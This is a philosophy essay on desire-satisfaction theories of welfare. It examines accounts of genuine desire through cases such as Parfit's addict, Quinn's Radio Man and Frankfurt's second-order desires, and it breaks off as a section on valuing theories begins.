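# What Makes a Desire Genuine: The Main Accounts, Their Counterexamples, and the Consequences for Measuring Welfare

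## Why desire theories of welfare need an account of genuine desire

A person's welfare, or well-being, is how well their life goes for them. A life can be useful or admirable and still go badly for the person living it. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) sorted theories of welfare into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them. On desire satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, and stronger desires count for more.

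A desire is satisfied when the thing wanted comes about, whether or not the person feels satisfied or even hears of it. Parfit gives the example of someone who strongly wants other people not to deceive him. If they do, a desire theory implies that his life is worse for it, even if he happily goes on believing them. A hedonist has to disagree, because the deception makes no difference to how his life feels to him.

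For most of the desire theory's history, philosophers brought it up in order to reject it. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* traces it from Callicles, whom Socrates argues against in Plato's *Gorgias*, through Thomas Hobbes to twentieth-century economists. A. C. Pigou, an early welfare economist, thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness and used desires, expressed in money, only as an indirect measure of them. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated getting what one prefers as welfare itself.

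Philosophers who favour the theory also tend to want to satisfy the resonance constraint. In 1986 Peter Railton wrote that a person's good must be connected in some way with what he would find "compelling or attractive" if he were rational and aware. Railton thought it would be an "intolerably alienated" conception of someone's good to suppose that it might fail to engage him in any such way. For example, it is hard to see how a lifetime of the best opera seats would benefit a man who has no interest in opera and never will. Fanciullo reports in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that many philosophers think Railton's remark expresses something true, though they agree little on exactly how to understand it.

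Wanting something is about the plainest way of finding it compelling, so the constraint seems to support a desire theory. Such a theory would also explain why friendship and knowledge, which rival theories list as goods, seem good for everyone, since nearly everyone wants them, as Heathwood points out. If someone truly has no interest in them, it is at least as plausible that they do him no good as that they do.

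But the constraint alone does not support the whole desire theory. Railton requires that nothing is good for you unless it can engage you. The desire theory adds that whenever you want something, getting it is good for you. To get from the constraint to the theory, you have to assume that every desire is a way of being engaged by something. Suppose some states move people to act, and are similar enough to desires to be called desires, but do not engage them at all. The constraint then gives no reason to count those states toward welfare, and it may give a reason to exclude them. Two imaginary cases have persuaded many philosophers that such states exist, or at least that satisfying some desires adds nothing to welfare.

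### The simple sum

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, gives the simplest version as three claims. Every satisfied desire is good in itself for the person who has it, and every frustrated desire is bad in itself. The size of the good or bad equals the strength of the desire. And the welfare in a life is the sum of all these goods and bads. Number a person's desires from 1 to n, let s be the strength of each, and let x be +1 if the person gets the thing and −1 if not. Then welfare, W, is

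W = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ

If a person's desire to finish a marathon has strength 6 and their desire to be home for dinner has strength 2, then finishing the marathon but missing dinner gives them a welfare score of 6 − 2 = 4.

Heathwood's version counts only basic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. A woman who wants snow in the mountains only for her ski trip gains nothing from the snow if she has to cancel the trip. His version also counts a desire only if the person still has it when they get what they wanted.

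Philosophers also dispute other parts of the formula. *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?* rejects the negative half, the claim that what is bad for you is not getting what you want. *Well-being and the problem of unstable desires* argues that how long someone holds a desire should matter as well as how strong it is. This second proposal is relevant to the addict discussed below, but it doesn't settle that case.

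A philosopher who thinks that only genuine desires count can build this into the sum by giving each desire a weight, g, between 0 and 1:

W = g₁s₁x₁ + g₂s₂x₂ + … + gₙsₙxₙ

If every g is 1, this is the simple theory again. A strict restriction uses only the values 0 and 1, while an account on which genuineness comes in degrees also uses the values in between. The weight g is separate from s, which is how powerful the desire is, so a desire of any strength can have a weight of 0. Frustrated desires are multiplied by g as well as satisfied ones, so if an addict's craving has weight 0, going without the drug is no loss in itself either. The pain of withdrawal would still be bad for her, because she has another desire, with full weight, not to be in pain.

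### The addict and Radio Man

Parfit imagines telling someone who believes in the simple sum that he is about to make her life go better by injecting her with an addictive drug. From then on, she will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is in itself neither pleasant nor painful, but it will become very painful if she doesn't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit will give her ample supplies, so she will be able to inject herself at once every morning. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and she will otherwise spend her days as she does now.

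Parfit grants that she would prefer not to become an addict and would always regret having become one. But these attitudes need not be strong, because her supply of the drug is secure and the only nuisance is having to remember to carry it. Her craving each morning could easily be far stronger than her wish to be rid of it.

So run the sum. Fifty years of mornings, ignoring leap days, is 50 × 365 = 18,250 cravings, every one of them satisfied. Say that each has strength 10 and that her wish to be free of the addiction has strength 2. To be as fair as possible to the wish, count it afresh every day. Then the addiction contributes

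18,250 × 10 − 18,250 × 2 = 146,000

If she had never met Parfit, her wish not to be an addict would have come true, which on the same daily count is worth at most 18,250 × 2 = 36,500. By the simple sum, Parfit has left her at least 109,500 units better off. The particular numbers are arbitrary. On this way of counting, she gains whenever the craving is more than twice as strong as the regret, and we could suppose it is a hundred times as strong. A second drug that caused a craving every evening would add another 182,500 units.

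This looks wrong because nothing in her life seems to have improved. Her days are the same as before, except that she now has an errand she doesn't enjoy and would rather not have. As Parfit notes, one need not be a hedonist to think so, since a person can believe that many things besides pleasure make a life better and still find none of them here. The question is whether having the craving and satisfying it is better for her than never having had it. Once she is addicted, taking the injection is certainly better for her than going without, which would cause her pain, but that is a different comparison.

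The standard defences of the simple theory do not obviously help. Heathwood's reply to many awkward desires is that satisfying them is good in itself but bad overall. A thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river benefits from quenching his thirst, but then he is sick for a day and a great many of his other desires go unsatisfied. This reply works for the river, but Parfit stipulates that the drug has no such ill effects, so nothing later outweighs the 18,250 satisfactions (Heathwood sets the case aside in that paper). Counting only basic desires does not help either, provided she wants the injection itself and not just relief from the pain to come. Taking into account how long desires last does shrink the total, because each craving is over in minutes while the regret may go on all day. But the total would be restored if a pump fed her the drug from morning to night and she craved it the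 whole time.

Parfit's own remedy was to drop the daily desires from the sum and count only preferences about one's life as a whole or large parts of it.

The other case is from Warren Quinn (1993), and Heathwood (2019) quotes it in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*. Quinn imagines being in a strange functional state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he feels no attraction to turning radios on. He cannot see how this state gives him any reason to turn them on, even when doing so has no downside.

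Quinn used the case of Radio Man to argue against the view that our reasons for action come from our desires. Heathwood applies it to welfare. He argues that if something would benefit you, you have some reason to do it. Radio Man has no reason to turn on radios, so turning them on does not benefit him. The simple sum, by contrast, implies that an afternoon spent turning on forty radios would be good for him, and better the stronger his disposition to turn them on.

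On a common functionalist theory, a desire is a state that combines with a person's beliefs to move them to act. Radio Man's state fits this definition, because he believes that turning the knob will turn on the radio, and he turns it. To keep the state out of the sum, a defender of the simple theory would have to add an account of what desire involves beyond being moved to act, or of why this desire does not count.

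### Real wanting, one's own wanting, and wanting for one's own sake

The usual response is that the addict's craving and Radio Man's disposition are not genuine desires. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* says that many desire theorists respond this way to stop compulsions from adding to welfare. But this response doesn't explain what makes a desire genuine, and the word "genuine" is ambiguous. Calling a desire not genuine may mean that the person does not really want the thing, or that they do want it but the desire is in some way not truly theirs.

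Radio Man is moved towards radios much as a thermostat is moved towards twenty degrees, so it is natural to ask whether this counts as wanting at all. With the addict, the objection seems at first to be that the desire is not her own. By stipulation her desire is extremely strong, but someone else caused it by injection, and she wishes it gone.

A desire can be open to one of these complaints without the other. In an earlier paper, Heathwood describes a sleepless man who watches infomercials until he wants nothing more than a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair. He clearly wants it, so any problem must lie in how he came to want it. Heathwood sees no problem, and thinks the man is better off if he is glad when the machine arrives and goes on being pleased with it. Now imagine a Radio Man who has thought about his quirk and accepted it. He doesn't disown it, and his friends would say it was just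 like him. Yet if turning on a radio still doesn't appeal to him at all, there is as much doubt as before about whether he wants to do it.

So an account might explain what real wanting is without explaining what makes a desire a person's own, or the reverse, and a desire might count for less on either ground. It can also be unclear which ground applies. Parfit describes how strong the addict's craving is and when it comes, and says that it is neither pleasant nor painful, but he does not say whether she finds the prospect of the injection appealing each morning. If she does not, her case may be more like Radio Man's than it first appeared. Heathwood now holds roughly this view. He treats both as people disposed to pursue something that does not attract them, and thinks that only desires involving attraction bear on welfare. Anyone who thinks the addict does long for the injection will have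 to find some other fault with that longing.

Some desires are real and the person's own, yet still seem to have nothing to do with that person's welfare. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with what people take to be a fatal disease. He feels for the stranger and strongly wants him to be cured. They never meet again, and later, unknown to Parfit, the stranger recovers. It is hard to believe that the recovery made Parfit's life go better. People want many things for others and for the world, and most of these seem to lie outside their own good. Philosophers call this the scope problem.

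Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, thinks we can solve the problem by recognizing that a desire has a target as well as a subject, an object and a strength. The target is the one for whose sake the person wants the thing. Suppose a woman up for a prestigious award accuses her father of wanting her to win for his own sake and not for hers. The accusation makes sense and may be true. His desire would have the same subject and object in either case, and we may suppose the same strength, so the two cases differ only in the target. In Barrett's notation, D(A, x, s, t) means that agent A desires, with strength s and for the sake of t, that x be the case. On this view, something is good for A to the extent that A desires it for A's own sake.

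Barrett's view explains why the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit Parfit, who wanted it for the stranger's sake. It also allows for self-sacrifice, which desire theorists have long struggled to explain. If the best outcome for me is whatever I most want, I can never knowingly choose what is worse for me. On Barrett's view I can, because what I most want may be something I want for your sake. The view also makes sense of close relationships, since a parent wants a child to do well both for the child's sake and for the parent's own, so the child's good fortune benefits the parent too.

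None of this helps with the addict, who wants the injection for herself. Barrett separates the scope problem from the problem of worthless desires, such as wanting to have exactly 92 friends, and offers his solution as a module that can be combined with any account of those. Genuineness should also be kept separate from scope. In the formula, scope determines which desires enter the sum for a given person, and g determines how much each of them weighs.

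Not everyone would divide the questions this way. Heathwood discusses a person who gives the last slice of pizza to a friend, falsely says he is full, and craves the slice all evening while still preferring that his friend had it. He got what he most wanted, yet he plainly made a sacrifice. Barrett can say that he wanted the friend to have it for the friend's sake. Heathwood prefers to look at how he wanted it, and hopes that the distinction that handles Radio Man will also handle this case. It may, but even if one distinction answers both questions, they are still worth asking separately, since an account could deal well with compulsions and badly with sacrifice.

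### What an account has to do

Philosophers have proposed restricting the theory to particular kinds of desire. Heathwood lists eight such restrictions and is inclined to reject them all. To judge between proposals, we need to know what would make one successful.

An account of genuine desire fails most obviously when it counts desires whose satisfaction seems to bring no benefit. Any account that credits the addict with most of her 182,500 units makes this mistake, unless its defender holds, as a few philosophers do, that every desire counts and that our reaction to the case is mistaken.

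A desire theory could easily avoid counting too much by setting every g to 0. The difficulty is to avoid it without excluding desires whose satisfaction does seem to benefit the person. Several desire theorists have proposed counting only desires about oneself or one's own life. This excludes the desire about the stranger with the disease, but Heathwood objects that it also excludes a fan's heartfelt desire that her team win. That desire is about the team, yet surely it is good for her when they win. Heathwood adds that hedonists would never leave out her pleasure in the victory, and sees no reason for desire theorists to leave out her desire. Changes that stop a theory from counting too much often make it count too little, and the reverse. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* finds that several existing proposals fit our judgements poorly across a range of cases, and offers two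 that it claims do better.

An account of genuine desire must also not assume what it sets out to explain. Defining a genuine desire as one whose satisfaction makes you better off would be circular, because the account is supposed to help us recognise which desires those are. The circularity is usually less obvious. Some philosophers hold that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of yourself would want for you as you actually are. But your informed self might despise your ignorance and wish you ill, so the natural fix is to stipulate that this adviser is benevolent and wants only to advance your well-being. As Heathwood observes, the theory then amounts to the claim that what is good for you is whatever someone who wants what is good for you would want for you.

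Barrett, however, gives a reason to be careful about alleging circularity. Suppose that wanting something for your own sake means wanting it under the description "good for me". The theory of what is good for you would then contain the phrase "good for", but only in describing your thoughts. Barrett compares a crude moral relativism on which an act is wrong if most people believe it is wrong. That view has many faults, but it is not circular, because facts about what people believe are distinct from facts about what is wrong. By the same reasoning, an account of genuine desire may appeal to a person's own judgement that something is good for her, but not to the fact that it is good for her. Barrett concedes that even an account that respects this limit can seem to leave something unexplained. He thinks his own view avoids this problem, because one can want something for a person's sake without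 thinking it will raise their welfare. For example, a parent may want a contented scoundrel of a son to become a better man, for the son's sake, even at some cost to the son's well-being.

The hardest demand on an account of genuine desire is to explain why satisfying genuine desires benefits a person when satisfying other desires does not. A rule could give weight 0 to morning cravings for injections and dispositions to turn on radios, and weight 1 to everything else. It would give the intuitive answer about the addict, Radio Man and the football fan without being circular, but nobody would accept it, because it would not explain why only some desires count. Barrett and Heathwood both take the demand seriously. Barrett uses cases like the father and the award to argue that desires have targets, without appealing to the scope problem. Heathwood shows that other philosophers had drawn his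 distinction between kinds of wanting for their own purposes. This helps answer the charge that they invented a distinction to suit their theories, but it does not yet show that the distinction matters to how well a life goes.

Which desires count as genuine depends on why desire seemed to matter to welfare. Railton's reason is that a person's good must be able to engage them. On that view, the desires that count should be those in which something does engage the person, so the main question is whether they really want it. Another reason is that people have special authority over what their own lives are to be like, which makes it much more important whether a desire is truly theirs. A philosopher may accept both reasons, but they need not favour the same desires. They could lead to different conclusions about an addict who longs for her injection every morning and wishes every evening that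 she did not.

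## Endorsement by second-order desires

Parfit's addict wishes that she did not want the drug, and intuitively this wish is what disqualifies her craving. Harry Frankfurt developed the underlying idea in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which is about free will and what makes someone a person. Other philosophers later applied the idea to value and welfare.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

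Frankfurt begins with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something. He uses "want" broadly. A man can want to do something even if the prospect stirs no feeling in him, he doesn't know that he wants to do it, or he would much rather do something else. At any time a person has many such desires, and most of them never lead to action. Frankfurt reserves "will" for the desire that moves the person to act, or would if he acted.

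People also have second-order desires, which are desires to have, or not to have, particular desires. Frankfurt thinks that no other animal seems to have them. Frankfurt (2005) later traced them to our ability to step back, observe what is going on in our own minds, and approve or disapprove of it.

Wanting to have a desire can mean wanting merely to feel it or wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and believes he could help them more if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. The physician wants to feel some real inclination to take it, but he doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he can't. By contrast, a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work wants that desire to determine what he does, not just to be one of the desires he has. Frankfurt calls this kind of want a second-order volition. The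 man must already want to concentrate, whereas the physician may not yet want the drug at all.

Frankfurt then describes three addicts whose cravings have the same physical cause and are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it without success. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he also has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should be the one that moves him. By siding with that desire, he makes it "more truly his own". He can therefore meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug is not his, even though the craving is literally one of his desires.

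The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would take steps to revive it.

The third addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, a creature with no second-order volitions. He may reason carefully about how to get the drug and may also want to refrain from taking it, but he doesn't care which desire moves him to act. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons, and says that wantons are not persons. One objection, from lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, is that an adult with no second-order volitions would surely still be a person.

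Frankfurt uses the three addicts to distinguish acting freely from having free will. Someone acts freely if he does what he wants because he wants to, and the desire that moves him is the one he wants to move him. He has free will if he is free to have the will he wants. The unwilling addict neither acts freely nor has free will. The willing addict takes the drug freely, and may be morally responsible for taking it, but he lacks free will because the craving would have moved him whatever he thought of it. Scanlon calls it only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he wants to act on.

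### From free will to welfare

Frankfurt says free will is worth having because it satisfies certain second-order desires, which are frustrated in people who lack it. But the simple sum can already count this, because second-order desires are desires too. The earlier calculation included the addict's wish to be free of her craving as a separate entry with a strength of 2, and 182,500 units of satisfied craving far outweighed it. Second-order desires would change the result only if they affected the weights of first-order ones.

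In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis argued that to value something is to desire to desire it. On this account, an addict who desires his high without desiring to desire it doesn't value it, however much he craves it. Lewis was writing about value in general, but his account becomes a theory of welfare if we add that a life goes well when the person gets what they value.

Three years earlier, Railton had applied a similar structure to a person's good. On his view, what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of him would want his actual self to want. The definition refers to the actual self's wants because the informed version's own wants may not suit someone who knows less. For example, the informed version has no use for directions to the station, which the actual self may need. Railton's view combines second-order desire with idealisation,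 and a philosopher can accept either without the other.

The simplest endorsement rule, which involves no idealisation, is that a desire is genuine if and only if the person wants to have it. In the weighted sum, g is 1 for each desire the person wants to have and 0 for all others.

Parfit's addict doesn't want to have her craving, so its weight is 0 and the 18,250 injections add nothing. Her wish not to be an addict still counts, at least for now. Because it goes unsatisfied, it contributes −36,500, whereas it would have contributed +36,500 if she had never met Parfit. By this rule, Parfit has left her 73,000 units worse off, whereas by the simple sum he left her 109,500 units better off. The rule treats Frankfurt's unwilling addict the same way, and if he also wants to have his desire to refrain, every relapse lowers his total.

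This is the right kind of result, and it depends only on the addict's own attitudes, not on any claim about whether drugs are bad for people. The rule gives the same result even if she longs for the injection every morning, provided that she wishes she didn't. It also appeals to anyone who thinks that people have special authority over what their lives should be like. The addict has rejected her desire for the drug, and it seems presumptuous to tell her that her life is going well because she keeps satisfying it.

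### Compulsions that people want to keep

Suppose that Frankfurt's physician begins to crave the drug. He wants to have this craving, so the rule gives it full weight and implies that a colleague who slipped him the drug would benefit him. But the physician wanted the craving only for what it would teach him, and never wanted it satisfied.

One might respond by requiring a second-order volition, so that a desire counts only if the person wants it to move them. This excludes the physician's craving, but it may count the craving of Parfit's addict again. She would rather not have the craving, but now that she has it and knows it will hurt within the hour, she may well want it to move her to inject the drug right away. A desire theorist could exclude both cravings by requiring that people want to have the desire and also want it to move them.

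Requiring endorsement by a second-order desire doesn't exclude useful compulsions. Suppose a night watchman has a compulsion to check locks. Checking them doesn't appeal to him and gives him no relief, but the compulsion makes him very good at his job, so he wants it to keep moving him. If he checks 200 doors a night and the compulsion has strength 5, on this account he gains 200 × 5 = 1,000 units of welfare a night from the checks alone. A colleague who checks the same doors for the same wage, but only because they are on the list, gains none of these units. The watchman does benefit from keeping his job, but it's hard to believe that he also benefits from each check.

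The physician and the watchman both want a desire for its effects. The simple sum set out earlier counts only desires for things for their own sake, a restriction that Heathwood has since come to doubt. A defender of the endorsement rule could add a similar restriction, and count a first-order desire only if the person wants to have that desire for its own sake. But people often want a desire for its effects when nothing is wrong with the desire. Suppose a man wants to like running because his doctor has frightened him about his heart. He comes to love running, but still thinks of this love only as an aid to his health. Under the amended rule, his runs are worth nothing to him in themselves, which seems false.

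The amendment also still counts some empty compulsions as genuine desires. Frankfurt places no restriction on the grounds for a second-order volition. It need not express a moral view, and a person may form one capriciously. So Radio Man might want, on a whim, to be a man who turns on radios. He still feels nothing when he turns them on, but his state is a desire in Frankfurt's broad sense, and he now endorses it for its own sake. The rule therefore counts every radio he turns on towards his welfare. He may gain something from being the sort of man he wants to be, but the satisfaction of his second-order desire already accounts for that gain, which shouldn't grow with each radio.

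Getting the drug is quite plausibly good for the willing addict, but this may not support the rule, because Frankfurt describes him as delighted, and delight is more than endorsement. If he had only a settled preference for staying addicted, without the delight, it would be much harder to see how each dose benefits him.

Someone else may also have caused the person's endorsement. Frankfurt allows that another person might have deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and thinks that both could then be fully responsible for his taking the drug. He may be right about responsibility. But suppose that Parfit's syringe held a second ingredient that made the woman want to have her craving and want it to move her. Under the rule, all 182,500 units would then count again, though she had gained only another injected attitude.

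### Loves that people disown

The rule also excludes desires that seem to matter a great deal. Imagine a man whose parents and teachers taught him that love between men is disgusting. He loves another man and spends every Sunday with him. The love harms nobody, and Sundays are the part of the week he looks forward to, but he is ashamed and wishes he did not want to go. The rule gives his desire a weight of 0, so under the rule the Sundays themselves add nothing to his welfare. If he stopped loving the man, this would count only as an improvement, because he would be rid of a desire he didn't want.

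In structure this man is just like the unwilling addict. He has a strong desire, a weaker desire to resist it, and a second-order preference for resisting. A rule that looks only at this structure has to treat the two men alike. A defender could answer that shame has corrupted the lover's second-order desire, and that only uncorrupted ones should affect the weights. But then we need to know what corrupts a second-order desire, and the answer to that question would be doing most of the work. (Some experiments suggest that people's own moral views influence which of someone's repudiated desires they regard as truly his, so our sympathy for this man is not beyond question either.)

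David Velleman raises a related worry about Frankfurt's account, using Freud's patient the Rat Man, who loved and hated his father but acknowledged the love and repressed the hatred. According to *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016), Velleman thinks that trying to disown an emotion made the patient ill, and that Frankfurt recommends much the same thing as a cure for ambivalence. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire in the unconscious, while refusing to identify with a desire does not. This is a fair reply about repression, but the man in love disowns his desire without repressing it. He knows exactly what he wants, and he still seems to lose something if he gives up his Sundays.

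People also disown desires for the sake of others. Peeters describes Sharon, who occasionally smokes medical marijuana and enjoys how alive it makes her feel, but wishes she didn't want it because she thinks she would be a better mother if she stopped. That reason is no evidence that smoking does nothing for her, and if she gave it up for her children, she would seem to be making a small sacrifice. The endorsement rule can't count this as a sacrifice, because it gives no weight to her desire to smoke.

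Heathwood describes a smoker who disowns a desire for the sake of his future good. The man resolves to quit, craves cigarettes almost constantly for a month, and resists, but the month is so hard that he would never want to repeat it. Heathwood presents this as a problem for the simple theory, because at every moment the man got what he most wanted, which was not to smoke. The endorsement rule makes the problem worse. If the desire not to smoke has strength 6 and the craving has strength 5, the simple sum, counting once a day, gives the month 30 × (6 − 5) = 30 units. If he endorses the first desire and disowns the second, the endorsement rule gives it 30 × 6 = 180. A defender can say that the craving was unpleasant and that the smoker had a genuine desire to avoid unpleasantness, which accounts for some of the difference. But in Heathwood's second version, the man dies of an unrelated aneurysm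 at the end of the month. It then seems that he would have been better off smoking, surely partly because he wanted the cigarettes so much.

People have never thought about most of their desires. Suppose a woman likes to sit in her shed and listen to the rain on its roof, and has never considered whether she wants to want this. Frankfurt points out that second-order volitions need not involve deliberation, since some people want to be kind and are kind without forethought or struggle. So the woman may have a standing second-order desire that she has never put into words. But she may also have none, and it would be odd if listening to the rain began to benefit her only once she asked herself whether she wanted to want it.

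We could instead count every desire except those the person wants not to have. The desire about the rain would then count, but so would the craving of the wanton addict, who has no attitude to it. Parfit could also restore his 182,500 units by adding something that stopped the woman from minding her desire. The rule would still exclude the love of the man who is ashamed of it.

### Why a second-order desire should settle the matter

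The calculation for Parfit's addict assumed that her wish not to be an addict counts. That wish is also a desire, so the rule should apply to it. We then have to ask whether she wants to have that wish and, if she does, whether she wants to have this further desire.

Suppose a desire is genuine only if the person has a *genuine* desire to have it. A finite mind has desires only up to some highest order. Unless a desire can endorse itself, nothing endorses the highest-order desires, so they are not genuine. The desires just below them then have no genuine endorsement, so they aren't genuine either, and so on down until every g is 0. We could avoid this by saying that endorsement by any second-order desire, genuine or not, is enough. But then the addict's wish to be rid of her craving might be no more truly hers than the craving is, and it is unclear why that wish should determine what is good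 for her.

Philosophers call these difficulties the regress and the problem of authority. Gary Watson raised both in *Free Agency* (1975), asking what gives second-order volitions "any special relation to 'oneself'". Peeters notes that a second-order desire is higher in the sense that it is about another desire, and that Frankfurt's account also needs it to have more authority. Being about another desire doesn't by itself give it that authority. A passing wish to be fonder of olives is about a desire, but it may matter much less to someone than their love of their work.

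Appealing to the highest order of desire a person has reached does not solve the problem. The man in love is ashamed of his love and wants to be rid of it. If he comes to wish he were less ashamed, he has a third-order desire against his second-order one, and perhaps his love counts again. If he then scolds himself for being too lenient, it stops counting. His welfare would rise and fall with each further reflection, even if nothing else in his life changed.

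Frankfurt recognized the regress in 1971 and answered that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. On his view, a man who wants without reservation to concentrate on his work can properly refuse to discuss whether he wants to want to want to concentrate. Watson replied that declaring the series closed is arbitrary. Adrian Piper develops this objection, arguing that a person cannot just decide that no questions remain, and that lacking the stamina for further self-examination doesn't give authority to the desires at which the person happened to stop.

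In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt admitted that he had been "terribly obscure" and compared evaluating desires to checking arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures can always check the result again, but stopping isn't arbitrary if no two results conflict and he expects any further check to agree. Similarly, a person can stop evaluating his desires when he finds no conflict or doubt and expects further evaluation to reveal none. Stopping is a decision that makes the desire fully his own. If he wants to congratulate an acquaintance but also, out of spite, to hurt him, he can decide for the first desire and make the second an "outlaw". He may still feel the outlawed desire, but it is no longer a candidate for satisfaction.

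This shows that someone can have a good reason to stop. But checking a sum is worthwhile because the sum has a correct answer. The checks help him find that answer, which does not depend on his decision. If there is also a correct answer about which desires are good for a person to satisfy, that answer determines their weight, and his decision is at best evidence of it. If there is no such answer, the comparison does not explain why his decision should carry authority.

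Holton (2009), in *Identification*, raises further problems. The arithmetic model suits someone checking a single view, but it doesn't obviously suit someone who has two conflicting desires and decides to embrace one of them. Frankfurt doesn't say what such a decision consists in, and it no longer seems to be a matter of desires. Decisions also don't guarantee consistency, since someone might decide for A over B, B over C, and C over A. The man who is ashamed of his love is still a problem for the account, because he may firmly decide against it and expect to go on deciding the same way.

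In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt tried to stop the regress without relying on any further act or attitude. On his account, people identify with a desire if they have a higher-order desire in its favour and are satisfied with that higher-order desire. This satisfaction is a condition of the person's whole psychology, and consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". It does not require the person to judge that all is well or to feel contented.

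Of Frankfurt's replies, this one deals best with the regress, because an absence is not another desire that the person would have to endorse. But the problem of authority is, if anything, harder. People can stop pressing for change because they are exhausted, or because nobody ever gave them reason to think that things could be different. If Parfit's addict, after years of mild regret, grows too tired to mind her cravings and decides she may as well want what she is going to want anyway, she is satisfied in Frankfurt's sense. Her cravings then count, even though her mornings are exactly as they were when she regretted having the cravings. The man in love might be satisfied with his shame in the same way.

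Peeters also finds satisfaction too weak a requirement, and thinks it conflicts with Frankfurt's own emphasis on being active in forming one's will. *Identification and Autonomy*, a dissertation on Frankfurt, argues that his notion of identification broadens until it no longer separates a person's own desires from alien ones. Holton notes that by this stage identification means acceptance, and that Frankfurt thinks we can identify with desires we don't approve of. A theory of welfare that adopted this later notion would count desires people merely put up with in themselves, as well as those they favour.

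*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* argues that Frankfurt's aim was to understand how someone can avoid being passive about what they care about, and that critics who complain about missing normative foundations often overlook this. He was not trying to say which satisfactions are good for people. The man who is ashamed of his love is estranged from part of himself, and Frankfurt describes his condition well. But it doesn't follow that this part of him has no bearing on how well his life goes.

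### What a person would endorse on reflection

The case of the woman in the shed suggests a different repair. We could replace actual endorsement with dispositional endorsement, which means that the person would endorse the desire if they thought about it. Lewis's theory has a similar form, since he defines values as what we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Applied to welfare, the proposal sets g to 1 if the person would want to have the desire after reflecting, and to 0 otherwise.

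The rain now counts, because if the woman ever did ask herself whether she wanted to enjoy it, she would presumably say yes. The rule also excludes the craving of an addict who has never thought about it but would be horrified if he did. And it explains why she doesn't begin to benefit on the day she reflects. Reflection only reveals a disposition she already had. (Infants and many animals can't reflect at all, so it is unclear what the proposal implies about them.)

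Whether the man in love endorses his desire depends on the conditions under which he reflects on it. If he thinks about it tonight, he will feel ashamed and disown it. To get a better verdict, we have to imagine him reflecting under improved conditions, perhaps after meeting couples who are not ashamed, or after learning where his shame came from. These conditions seem fair, but we chose them because we already believed that his love was good for him. His old teachers would choose different conditions and get a different answer. Lewis himself says that his definition leaves open which conditions are ideal. We can't define them as the conditions that lead people to endorse what is good for them, because the account would then be circular.

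Reflection can also change what it is supposed to reveal. A man who enjoys singing to his dog might, if he examined the habit, find it ridiculous and want to be rid of it, but the singing may still add something to his life now. Other people would talk themselves into endorsing almost anything they already do. The result may also depend on when someone reflects. The addict might endorse her craving in the morning, when she longs for her injection, and reject it in the evening, when she regrets it, even if she thinks equally carefully both times.

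Dispositional endorsement still counts too many desires as genuine. The watchman would still endorse his compulsion on reflection, since it is useful, and Radio Man might still endorse his on a whim. The problem of authority also becomes harder to answer. Unlike an actual second-order desire, a merely possible one is not part of the person's life, so defenders of the proposal have to explain why an attitude she would have had, but never did, should determine whether the rain is good for her this afternoon.

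A plausible explanation is that she would endorse listening to the rain because it appeals to her, or because she would judge it a good way to spend an hour. The appeal or the judgement would then matter more than the second-order desire it would produce. Watson drew a similar conclusion about free action. He thought that a person's standpoint lies in what she values, meaning what she judges to be good or worthwhile, and not in a further desire about her desires.

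## Endorsement by values, plans and whole-life preferences

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, imagines a mother who has a sudden urge to drown the screaming baby she is bathing, to show how a desire can move people towards something they don't value. The urge is a desire in Frankfurt's broad sense, but the mother sees no value in drowning her child, even before she considers the reasons against it. By contrast, a polite guest who leaves the last slice of cake still thinks that eating it would have been worth something.

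On Watson's account, a person's values are the considerations that, together with their factual beliefs, lead them to judge what is best to do. Their motives are whatever moves them to act. Values and motives mostly overlap, but people act unfreely when something they don't value moves them.

This offers an answer to the problem of authority, because a judgement about what is worth doing isn't just another desire. People form such judgements to settle what to do. Watson also thought that Frankfurt had misdescribed reflection. A woman who is offered a job abroad usually asks whether the job is worth taking, rather than which desire she wants to be moved by, and she may decide that it is before she has any desire for it. She can question her values too, but only by relying on other values, so she never needs approval from a standpoint outside them all.

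We can turn this into an account of genuine desire by setting g to 1 if the person judges that the thing they want is worth having for its own sake, and to 0 otherwise. The night watchman is glad of his compulsion to check locks, but he sees no point in checking the two-hundredth lock beyond his wages and the building's security, so the checks themselves add nothing. The Radio Man who wants, on a whim, to be a man who turns on radios still sees nothing worthwhile in a radio's being on. The runs do count for the man who took up running for his heart, because he now thinks a run is worth having whatever it does for his heart.

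The man who is ashamed of loving another man fares no better than before, because he judges his Sundays disgusting.

### Welfare as the fulfilment of values

Several philosophers base theories of welfare on valuing. According to Mogensen's *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025), these theories share the claim that something is good for a person if and only if she values it under the right conditions. The philosophers disagree about what valuing is, and so about how much desire has to do with welfare.

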